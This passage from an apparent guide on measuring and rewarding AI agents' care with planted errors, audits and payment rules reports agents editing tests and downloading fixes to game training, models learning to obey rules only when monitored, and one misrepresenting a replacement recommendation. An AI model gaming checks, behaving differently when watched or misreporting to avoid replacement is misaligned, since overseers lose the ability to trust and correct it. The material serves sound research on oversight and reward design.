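The second average measures how far the judge's guesses are too high or too low, and the formula subtracts it. The margin of error is

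1.96 × √(variance of (*f* − *Y*) ÷ *n* + variance of *f* ÷ *N*).

Suppose the judge reports a missed flaw in 190 of the 7,600 unaudited claims, or 2.5%. Among the 400 audited claims, it reports nine, including six of the eight that the auditors found. That is one too many in 400, or 0.25%, and subtracting this from 2.5% gives an estimate of 2.25%. The margin of error is about 1.15 percentage points, compared with 1.37 for the audits alone. To get the same precision from audits alone, the firm would have to audit about 570 claims instead of 400.

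The firm can turn this into a catch rate. An estimate of 2.25% means about 180 missed flaws in a year's 8,000 claims. If staff investigated everything the agent flagged and confirmed 240 flaws, the agent caught 240 of about 420, or 57%. Allowing for the margin of error, the range is about 47% to 73%. This range is narrower than 39% to 78%, partly because it uses all 240 confirmed catches instead of the 12 in the audit.

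The method has several conditions:

- The audited and unaudited claims have to come from the same stream, with the audited ones chosen at random. The firm can't put its 200 planted claims into the large group, because that would bring back the bias it is trying to remove.
- The firm has to settle on the judge before it sees the audit results. It can use planted claims to choose and adjust the judge, since it knows their answers. If the judge turns out to be worse on natural flaws, the correction allows for that.
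- The auditors have to be right, because the formula treats their verdicts as the truth.
- The sample has to be large enough for the margin to be reliable. Here it depends on only five claims where the judge and the auditors disagreed, so it is approximate.

A bad judge can make the estimate less precise than one based on the audits alone. *PPI++* (2023) addresses this by using the data to choose how much weight to give the predictions. To plan an audit, the firm can use *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026), which gives formulas for the number of accurate labels needed. If the predictions are uninformative, these formulas reduce to the ordinary sample-size formulas.

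Planted items are most useful between audits, because the firm gets new results every month. But it shouldn't use them to calculate a new audited rate. At the last audit, the agent missed 8% of planted flaws and 40% of natural ones. A rise to 12% on planted flaws next quarter could mean a miss rate on natural flaws of 44%, if both rates rose by the same number of points, or 60%, if both rose in the same proportion. The firm has no basis for choosing between these, so a clear change in the planted results should lead to a new audit.

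The table compares the three methods for the expense claims. It assumes that a planted flaw takes half an hour to make and check, and that each auditor spends half an hour on a claim.

| Method | Cost | Likely bias | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted items | Half an hour of staff time per flaw | Catch rate too high if the flaws are easy or recognisable, too low if they are unusually hard | Results as soon as the agent finishes |
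| Deep audit by two people | About 20 hours per natural flaw found | Catch rate too high if the auditors miss the same flaws as the agent | Weeks |
| Log review by a language model | Computing time, plus staff time to check a sample of verdicts | Misses careless work that leaves no trace in the log, and raises false alarms | Hours, once someone has tested the judge |

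## Rewarding agents for catching planted items

So far the invoice firm has used planted invoices only to measure how careful its agent is. Rewarding the agent for catching them might also make it more careful. A company can pay people for catching planted items, and a developer can similarly reward a model through *reinforcement learning*, in which the model attempts a task many times, a program scores each attempt, and the training makes high-scoring behaviour more common.

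### When care pays

Suppose the firm plants errors in a share *q* of the invoices. Checking an invoice carefully raises the chance of catching an error by *d* and costs the agent *c*. Missing a planted error costs it *L*. Missing a natural error costs it nothing, because nobody knows about the error. Care therefore pays when

*q* × *d* × *L* > *c*.

If careful checking raises the catch rate from 35% to 95%, *d* is 0.6. If an agent loses 100 points for missing a planted error and 3 points for checking an invoice carefully, the threshold is 3 ÷ (0.6 × 100), or 5%. Planting errors in 6% of the invoices is enough, provided those invoices look like the others. At that rate, a careful check saves the agent 3.6 points on average, more than the 3 it loses by checking.

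A language model doesn't get tired, but a developer may deduct points for long answers or limit the number of steps, which leaves less time for other invoices. If checking neither loses points nor takes time from other invoices, a careful agent scores higher however few invoices the firm plants. The firm can also plant fewer invoices and raise the penalty. At the 2% suggested earlier for normal work, the penalty would have to exceed 250 points.

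An error rate just above the threshold isn't much use in training, because the scores are noisy. When 6% of invoices have planted errors, a careful agent is ahead by only 0.6 points per invoice, while a single miss loses 100. The agent would have to process about 4,300 invoices carefully and another 4,300 carelessly before the difference exceeded its margin of error. If half of the invoices had planted errors, about 13 processed each way would be enough. Developers therefore have a good reason to train on material full of flaws, even though a model used to finding errors in half of its invoices may check differently when errors are rare.

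### What a cue does to the reward

Now suppose that 90% of the planted invoices have a visible cue, such as a supplier with no previous bills, and that 10% of the ordinary ones have it too. In a stack of 1,000 with 60 planted invoices, the cue appears on 54 planted and 94 ordinary ones. An invoice with the cue has a 36% chance of being planted, and one without it has a 0.7% chance. Careful checking is worth about 22 points where the cue appears and 0.4 points elsewhere. The agent gives up 3 points for each careful check, so checking carefully is worthwhile only where the cue appears.

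The table shows how many points an agent would lose on average over the whole stack.

| Behaviour | Cost of checking | Penalties for misses | Total lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checks every invoice carefully | 3,000 | 300 | 3,300 |
| Checks carefully only where the cue appears | 444 | 660 | 1,104 |
| Never checks carefully | 0 | 3,900 | 3,900 |

The second agent does best by a wide margin, although it catches only 41% of the natural errors, as in the earlier example of selective diligence. To make care worthwhile for the agent even when the cue is absent, the firm would have to plant errors in about 32% of the invoices or raise the penalty to 710 points. Removing the cue is usually easier, if the firm can find it.

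### Payment rules based on gold questions

Crowdsourcing companies have long tied workers' pay to gold questions. The simplest rule is a pass mark, such as the 70% accuracy that CrowdFlower required. Ipeirotis argues in *Crowdsourcing using Mechanical Turk* that good workers have no reason to do better than the pass mark, and that workers just below it lose the job even though their answers are useful.

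He proposes paying the full price to anyone who meets the required quality, and paying others less, depending on how many of them the company would need to reach it. For example, if three workers are each right 80% of the time and make independent mistakes, their majority answer is right about 90% of the time. A company that needs 90% accuracy could pay each of them about a third of the full price.

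A pass mark causes the same problem in training. If an agent scores one point for catching at least 14 of 20 planted errors and nothing otherwise, an agent that reliably catches 16 gains nothing by catching the other four. The firm can avoid this by giving points for each error caught.

#### Double or nothing

Paying for each right answer encourages workers to guess. Shah and Zhou (2014), in *Double or Nothing*, wanted workers to answer only when they were reasonably sure, and to choose "I'm not sure" otherwise. In their example, a job contains three gold questions and the reward starts at 10 cents. It doubles for each gold question the worker gets right, stays the same for each one the worker skips, and drops to zero if the worker gets any wrong. A worker can earn at most 80 cents.

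If a worker thinks an answer has a probability *p* of being right, giving it multiplies the expected reward by 2*p* when the question is gold. Skipping leaves the reward unchanged, so answering raises the expected reward only if *p* is above 50%. To set a different threshold *T*, the company multiplies the reward by 1/*T* for each right answer. Shah and Zhou proved that no other rule gives workers this incentive and also pays the minimum to anyone whose attempted gold answers are all wrong.

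They compare the doubling rule with one that adds up separate payments for each gold question. In the 80-cent example, the additive rule would pay about 27 cents for a right answer and half as much for a skipped one. Someone who guessed at random between two options would average 40 cents, the same as someone who skipped everything. Under the doubling rule, both would average 10 cents. In preliminary experiments with more than 900 combinations of worker and task, the doubling rule significantly reduced errors at the same or lower cost.

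For the invoice agent, a rule like this would discourage both guessing and returning every invoice for human review. But it suits short jobs better than long ones. An agent that handles 95% of planted invoices correctly would get through 20 of them without a mistake only 36% of the time, so most of its attempts would score zero. After one mistake on a planted invoice, the agent could not raise its score by checking the rest carefully.

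#### Paying workers for agreement

Gold answers are expensive, so some schemes pay workers for agreeing with one another instead. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, point out that careless workers can agree too. Students who grade each other's essays could all base their marks on length or grammar, which they can judge at a glance. Their marks would match without anyone reading an essay properly. The researchers studied schemes that use only the workers' reports and need no advance knowledge of how those reports should be distributed. They proved that for every such scheme, there are situations in which all the workers do better by reporting the easy observation.

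The remedy is spot checks, in which a trusted person, such as a teaching assistant, grades a random share of the essays. In the simplest version, a student's reward depends on agreement with the trusted grade if the essay has one, and is fixed otherwise. The lowest share of checks that makes effort worthwhile is the one at which the expected gain just offsets the effort. The same condition applies to planted invoices, with *d* × *L* here being the extra reward that a careful student earns when the essay is checked. Two of the researchers had helped run such a system in a large class for three years and reported that it worked well.

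The two ideas can be combined by also rewarding students for agreement on the unchecked essays. Gao and colleagues proved that, for all the schemes of this class they knew of, this never reduces the number of spot checks needed and can increase it. Suppose copies of an agent sort emails, and careful work again takes effort worth 3 points and gains 60 on a checked email. Each copy also gets 10 points for matching another copy on an unchecked email, and all of them skim. If a copy that reads properly would disagree with the others a fifth of the time, it loses an average of 2 points per unchecked email. The spot checks have to make up for this loss as well as the effort, so the share of emails that must be checked rises from 5% to about 8%.

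Copies of one model probably notice the same superficial features, so rewarding them for agreement is risky. Paying people for agreement can still save money, because several ordinary workers may cost much less than one expert. *Spot Check Equivalence* (2024) proposes a scale for judging such schemes. A score of 0 means a scheme is no better than paying at random, and 1 means it works as well as a spot-checking scheme that has the right answer to every task.

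### Showing workers which questions were gold

To keep its planted invoices secret, the firm has avoided telling the agent which ones it missed. People can work better when they get this feedback. In *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help*, workers drew a box around every face in a photograph. Each photograph had 1 to 14 faces, and accuracy fell as the number rose. The researchers scored each face by how closely the worker's box overlapped the correct one, with zero for a missed face. Workers without feedback averaged 73.7 out of 100.

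Another group got gold questions at regular intervals, about one photograph in five. After submitting a gold photograph, these workers saw which faces they had missed and how accurate each box was. They averaged 75.5. The alternatives to feedback, including higher pay for photographs with more faces and splitting the work into smaller pieces, did not improve on 73.7.

The researchers then designed a stronger version, which started with frequent gold questions and made them rarer as the worker continued. It also showed workers their running accuracy, paid bonuses for good work, and blocked people who kept failing. The average rose to 79.3, mostly because workers did better on the photographs with many faces. This suggests they were more careful, because those photographs required the most effort.

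Some of the improvement may be due to careless workers leaving, because many people in the groups with feedback stopped after a few tasks. The final version also combined several changes, so it isn't clear which of them helped. In a separate comparison, workers averaged 74.7 with a bonus and 75.5 with a warning, which is not a significant difference.

Continued feedback seems to help keep accuracy from declining. Accuracy fell over time in the group without feedback and in a group that got all of it at the start, but stayed steady when gold questions continued throughout. Ipeirotis describes less direct feedback, in which bad answers led to frustrating delays, such as images that failed to load. About 15% of the spammers began to submit good work, but the delays had no effect on automated programs posing as workers.

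The face-drawing workers saw feedback only after submitting an answer, so they couldn't tell in advance which photographs were gold. They could still have flagged those photographs for other workers, a risk noted in the paper. Reinforcement learning has a similar weakness. Although the score comes after the attempt, a model that sees the same planted item many times may learn that item instead of learning to check.

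### Training runs with planted bugs

Developers already train models on planted bugs. Wu and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, on their machine-learning projects, each of which had one to ten planted bugs. In one project, the bug added random noise to the final predictions without changing the score available to the model while it worked. Before this training, the model kept adjusting the project to improve that score. After it, the model read the code that produced the final predictions, removed the noise and recovered the project's full performance, though it also made an unnecessary change elsewhere. This is a single example, chosen to illustrate the difference.

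*Honesty Is a Race* (2026) uses a reward that accounts for false alarms. A model reads a short program and calls it correct or gives an input that makes it fail. Half of the programs in the training set contain a planted bug. The model gets 0.3 points for calling any program correct, even a buggy one, and *r* points for an input that exposes a bug. It gets nothing for an input that doesn't, so a false alarm earns 0.3 points less than calling the program correct.

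If *r* is too low, the model can score highest by calling every program correct without reading it. Before its training, a small model called 62% of the buggy programs buggy and 71% of the correct ones correct, and 61% of its proposed inputs were valid. If that 61% applies to the buggy programs it flagged, *r* would have to be above about 0.72 for the model to average more than the 0.3 points it would get by calling every program correct.

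A fixed set of planted bugs can also become too easy. *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (2025) addresses this by training a model to plant bugs as well as fix them. The planter gets the highest reward when the fixer rarely succeeds but does not always fail. The fixer's failed repairs also become new bugs, which resemble the mistakes programmers make in normal work.

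An agent can repair a planted bug by taking a shortcut, without being careful. *LEGO-RL* (2026) reports several shortcuts that coding agents took during development of a training system. Depending on the setting, agents read the project's history in 4.6% to 20.5% of cases and edited the test files in 2.4% to 19.4%. In 1.9%, they downloaded the correct fix. In another 2.5%, the grading program applied the correct fix, so the score had little to do with the agent's work. The researchers then hid the history, blocked downloads and withheld the tests until grading. Without these measures, training would have rewarded the shortcuts.

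### Always careful, or careful when checked?

Even with these shortcuts closed, the reward can fail to encourage checking items that aren't planted. Suppose a developer scores models only on planted invoices. One model checks every invoice, and another checks only the planted ones, which it recognises perfectly. Both catch the same planted errors and get the same score, so training doesn't favour the first. If each check lowers the score, the second model scores higher.

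Mitrani Hadida, Jaworski and colleagues (2026) studied a closely related problem in *Training Natural Schemers*. They asked whether reinforcement learning could lead a model to obey a rule only while someone was monitoring it, even if the reward didn't favour this behaviour and nobody had shown it to the model.

#### Four traits and three jobs

The researchers started with Kimi K2.6, an open model, and gave it four traits that they thought ordinary training could produce:

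1. It tries to help people as much as possible over time, and values its own survival only as a means to that.
2. It follows rules because of their consequences, and doesn't value obedience for its own sake.
3. It acts on realistic probabilities instead of worst cases.
4. It understands how monitoring works.

They taught the first three traits with 11,298 synthetic documents, none of which mentioned monitoring of the model. Several hundred example tasks then reinforced the first two traits, and another 100 examples taught the fourth. Most of those 100 examples came in pairs, in which the model took the same actions with and without a monitor. The model could therefore learn what a monitoring file meant, but the examples didn't teach it to behave differently when monitored.

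The reinforcement learning used three simulated jobs, each with a company rule that conflicted with helping the user. In the sales job, the rule was to sell the expensive Pro plan to customers who needed only the free one. In the coding job, the rule was to skip an automatic check for free users instead of fixing the errors the check would find. In the question-answering job, the rule was to pass questions on sensitive topics to a weaker model.

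A file in the workspace recorded whether a reviewer was watching. According to the policy document, a violation found under review could halt the model's deployment. Obeying the rule always earned the highest score. In the sales job, for example, the model got 1 for opening a Pro checkout and 0 for anything else. Because every training session was monitored, a model that obeyed only under monitoring would have earned the same scores as one that always obeyed.

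#### Results

The researchers trained four copies of the model for each job. They stopped training when compliance under monitoring levelled off, as a developer without data on unmonitored behaviour might. The table shows the average gap between monitored and unmonitored compliance.

| Job | Gap before reinforcement learning | Gap afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Sales | 10 points | 95 points |
| Coding | 1 point | 61 points |
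| Question answering | 18 points | 43 points |

The gap varied between copies. Training for one coding copy stopped so early that its gap was only 2 points, but the gap grew to about 50 points when training continued.

The models' written reasoning changed as well. Before reinforcement learning, 2% to 26% of monitored sessions, depending on the job, contained reasoning about oversight as a means to an end. Afterwards, 92% to 100% did. In one sales session, the model weighed the cost to one shop of an unnecessary plan against the loss to all future visitors if the company withdrew the model.

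Every copy also had a gap in the two jobs it hadn't trained for. In sales and coding, the gap persisted when the researchers moved the information about monitoring into a log file or the model's instructions. When they removed that information, the Kimi models broke the rule about half the time.

#### The control model

A control model saw only the 100 examples about monitoring before getting the same reinforcement learning. It developed no gap in the coding job, where it rarely opened the monitoring file, or in question answering, where it obeyed the rule with or without a monitor. In the sales job, its four copies had gaps of 39, 31, 12 and 6 points.

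Mitrani Hadida and colleagues think these sales gaps arose because the copies hadn't yet extended the rule to unmonitored sessions. Further training reduced the 31-point gap in one copy to 9 points. They conclude that the effect came from the earlier training, not from reinforcement learning alone. But the control had much less of that earlier training, so the comparison can't show whether the content of the traits or the amount of training was responsible.

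#### How far the result extends

The researchers repeated the sales experiment with other open models. Three of four copies of Qwen3.8-27B reached gaps of 96 to 100 points, and the fourth reached 87 with more training. Of the two copies whose reasoning they analysed, one mostly cited the company's policy rather than the consequences of being caught. A larger Qwen model's gap fell from 31 points to 25 after reinforcement learning. The experiment failed with the Nemotron models, two of which rarely opened the monitoring file.

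The gap doesn't always last, either. In question answering, it had vanished or nearly vanished in three of the four copies by late in training, because they had begun to obey the rule even when they weren't monitored. The researchers had also chosen the traits, and the wording of users' requests, to favour this kind of reasoning. They used AI judges to classify the reasoning and hadn't yet compared the results with human judgements.

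None of this is direct evidence about carelessness. In the coding job, the models did more work without a monitor, because they fixed errors that the rule told them to skip. They broke rules to help users, whereas an agent that skims invoices saves effort. But the reward has the same problem in both cases, because behaviour that never affects the score can persist through training or even become more common.

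### Designing a better reward

#### Penalise false alarms

A reward for catches alone would favour an agent that flags everything, so the firm should also subtract *F* points for flagging a planted invoice that is correct. If the agent thinks an invoice has a probability *p* of being wrong, and a miss costs *L*, flagging it pays when

*p* > *F* ÷ (*F* + *L*).

With a penalty of 100 points for a miss and 25 for a false alarm, the agent should flag anything with more than a 20% chance of being wrong. The firm can choose *F* by comparing the cost of investigating a correct invoice with the cost of paying a wrong one. If *F* is too high, the agent won't report errors it has good reason to suspect. This penalty improves the agent's judgement on planted invoices, but it doesn't stop the agent from skimming the ordinary ones.

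#### Leave some kinds of flaw out of training

The firm can train the agent on wrong amounts and test it on duplicate bills. Suppose training raises the catch rate for wrong amounts from 65% to 95%, but the rate for duplicates only from 60% to 62%. The agent has learned to find wrong amounts, but there is little sign that it has become more careful in general. If the rate for duplicates had instead risen to 80%, the training would probably have had a broader effect.

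The test flaws have to differ in kind from the training flaws. *Honesty Is a Race* sets aside 181 programming problems for testing, but their bugs come from the same types of small edit as the training bugs. That tests whether a model can handle new programs, which is easier than handling new kinds of bug. Similarly, the behaviour in Mitrani Hadida and colleagues' study carried over between three jobs with the same basic structure, but not to a test in which a spreadsheet contained a recommendation to replace the model. In that test, the model misrepresented the recommendation in 13% of runs before reinforcement learning and in about 5% to 11% afterwards.

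#### Include audited ordinary items

The firm can also base part of the reward on a deep audit of ordinary invoices, which the agent can't single out in advance. Gao and colleagues' spot checks work this way, since the teaching assistant regrades an ordinary essay.

The drawback is that audits are expensive. In the earlier example, only one expense claim in 400 was both wrong and audited. With the same values for *d* and *c*, being careful would raise the agent's expected reward only if the penalty for a miss were more than 2,000 points. Penalties that rare and large make the training signal very noisy. A developer could use planted items for most of the training and give the few audited items extra weight.

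In Mitrani Hadida and colleagues' jobs, the equivalent would be to score some sessions that have no live reviewer. A model that obeyed the rule only when monitored would then score lower than one that always obeyed. The researchers trained only on monitored sessions, so it isn't yet known how well this works. The developer would also have to avoid lying to the model. It could truthfully write "no live reviewer, but we may audit this session later" in a file, but not that nobody will ever check.

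#### Keep some planted items for measurement

An agent's catch rate on items it trained on is a poor measure of its care, because it may have memorised them. Before training begins, the firm should randomly set aside some planted items and never use them in the reward. If the agent catches 95% of the training items and 80% of those set aside, 80% is the better estimate of its care.

Even that estimate can be too high if both sets share a cue, since the agent can learn it from one set and use it on the other. Someone else should therefore make the measurement items, preferably by a different method and from different source invoices. After training, the firm should also repeat the sorting test and the tests for selective diligence, because the model may have learned to recognise planted items that it couldn't before.

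The sales job shows why a developer needs a measurement separate from the reward. Compliance reached nearly 100% under monitoring, so the training appeared to have worked, but it stayed near zero without monitoring. The researchers also ran standard safety tests and thought the changes they found were unlikely to make a developer reject the model.

Measurement items tend to overstate an agent's catch rate if the firm also uses them to choose which version to keep. Suppose it trains ten versions of an agent, each with a true catch rate of 80%, and tests them all on the same 200 planted errors. If the results vary independently, the top-scoring version will catch about 84% by luck. The firm should choose a version with one set of items and measure it with another. The same applies to a firm that does no training but tries ten sets of instructions and keeps the one with the highest catch rate.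 It needs new planted items to find out how careful the agent is.
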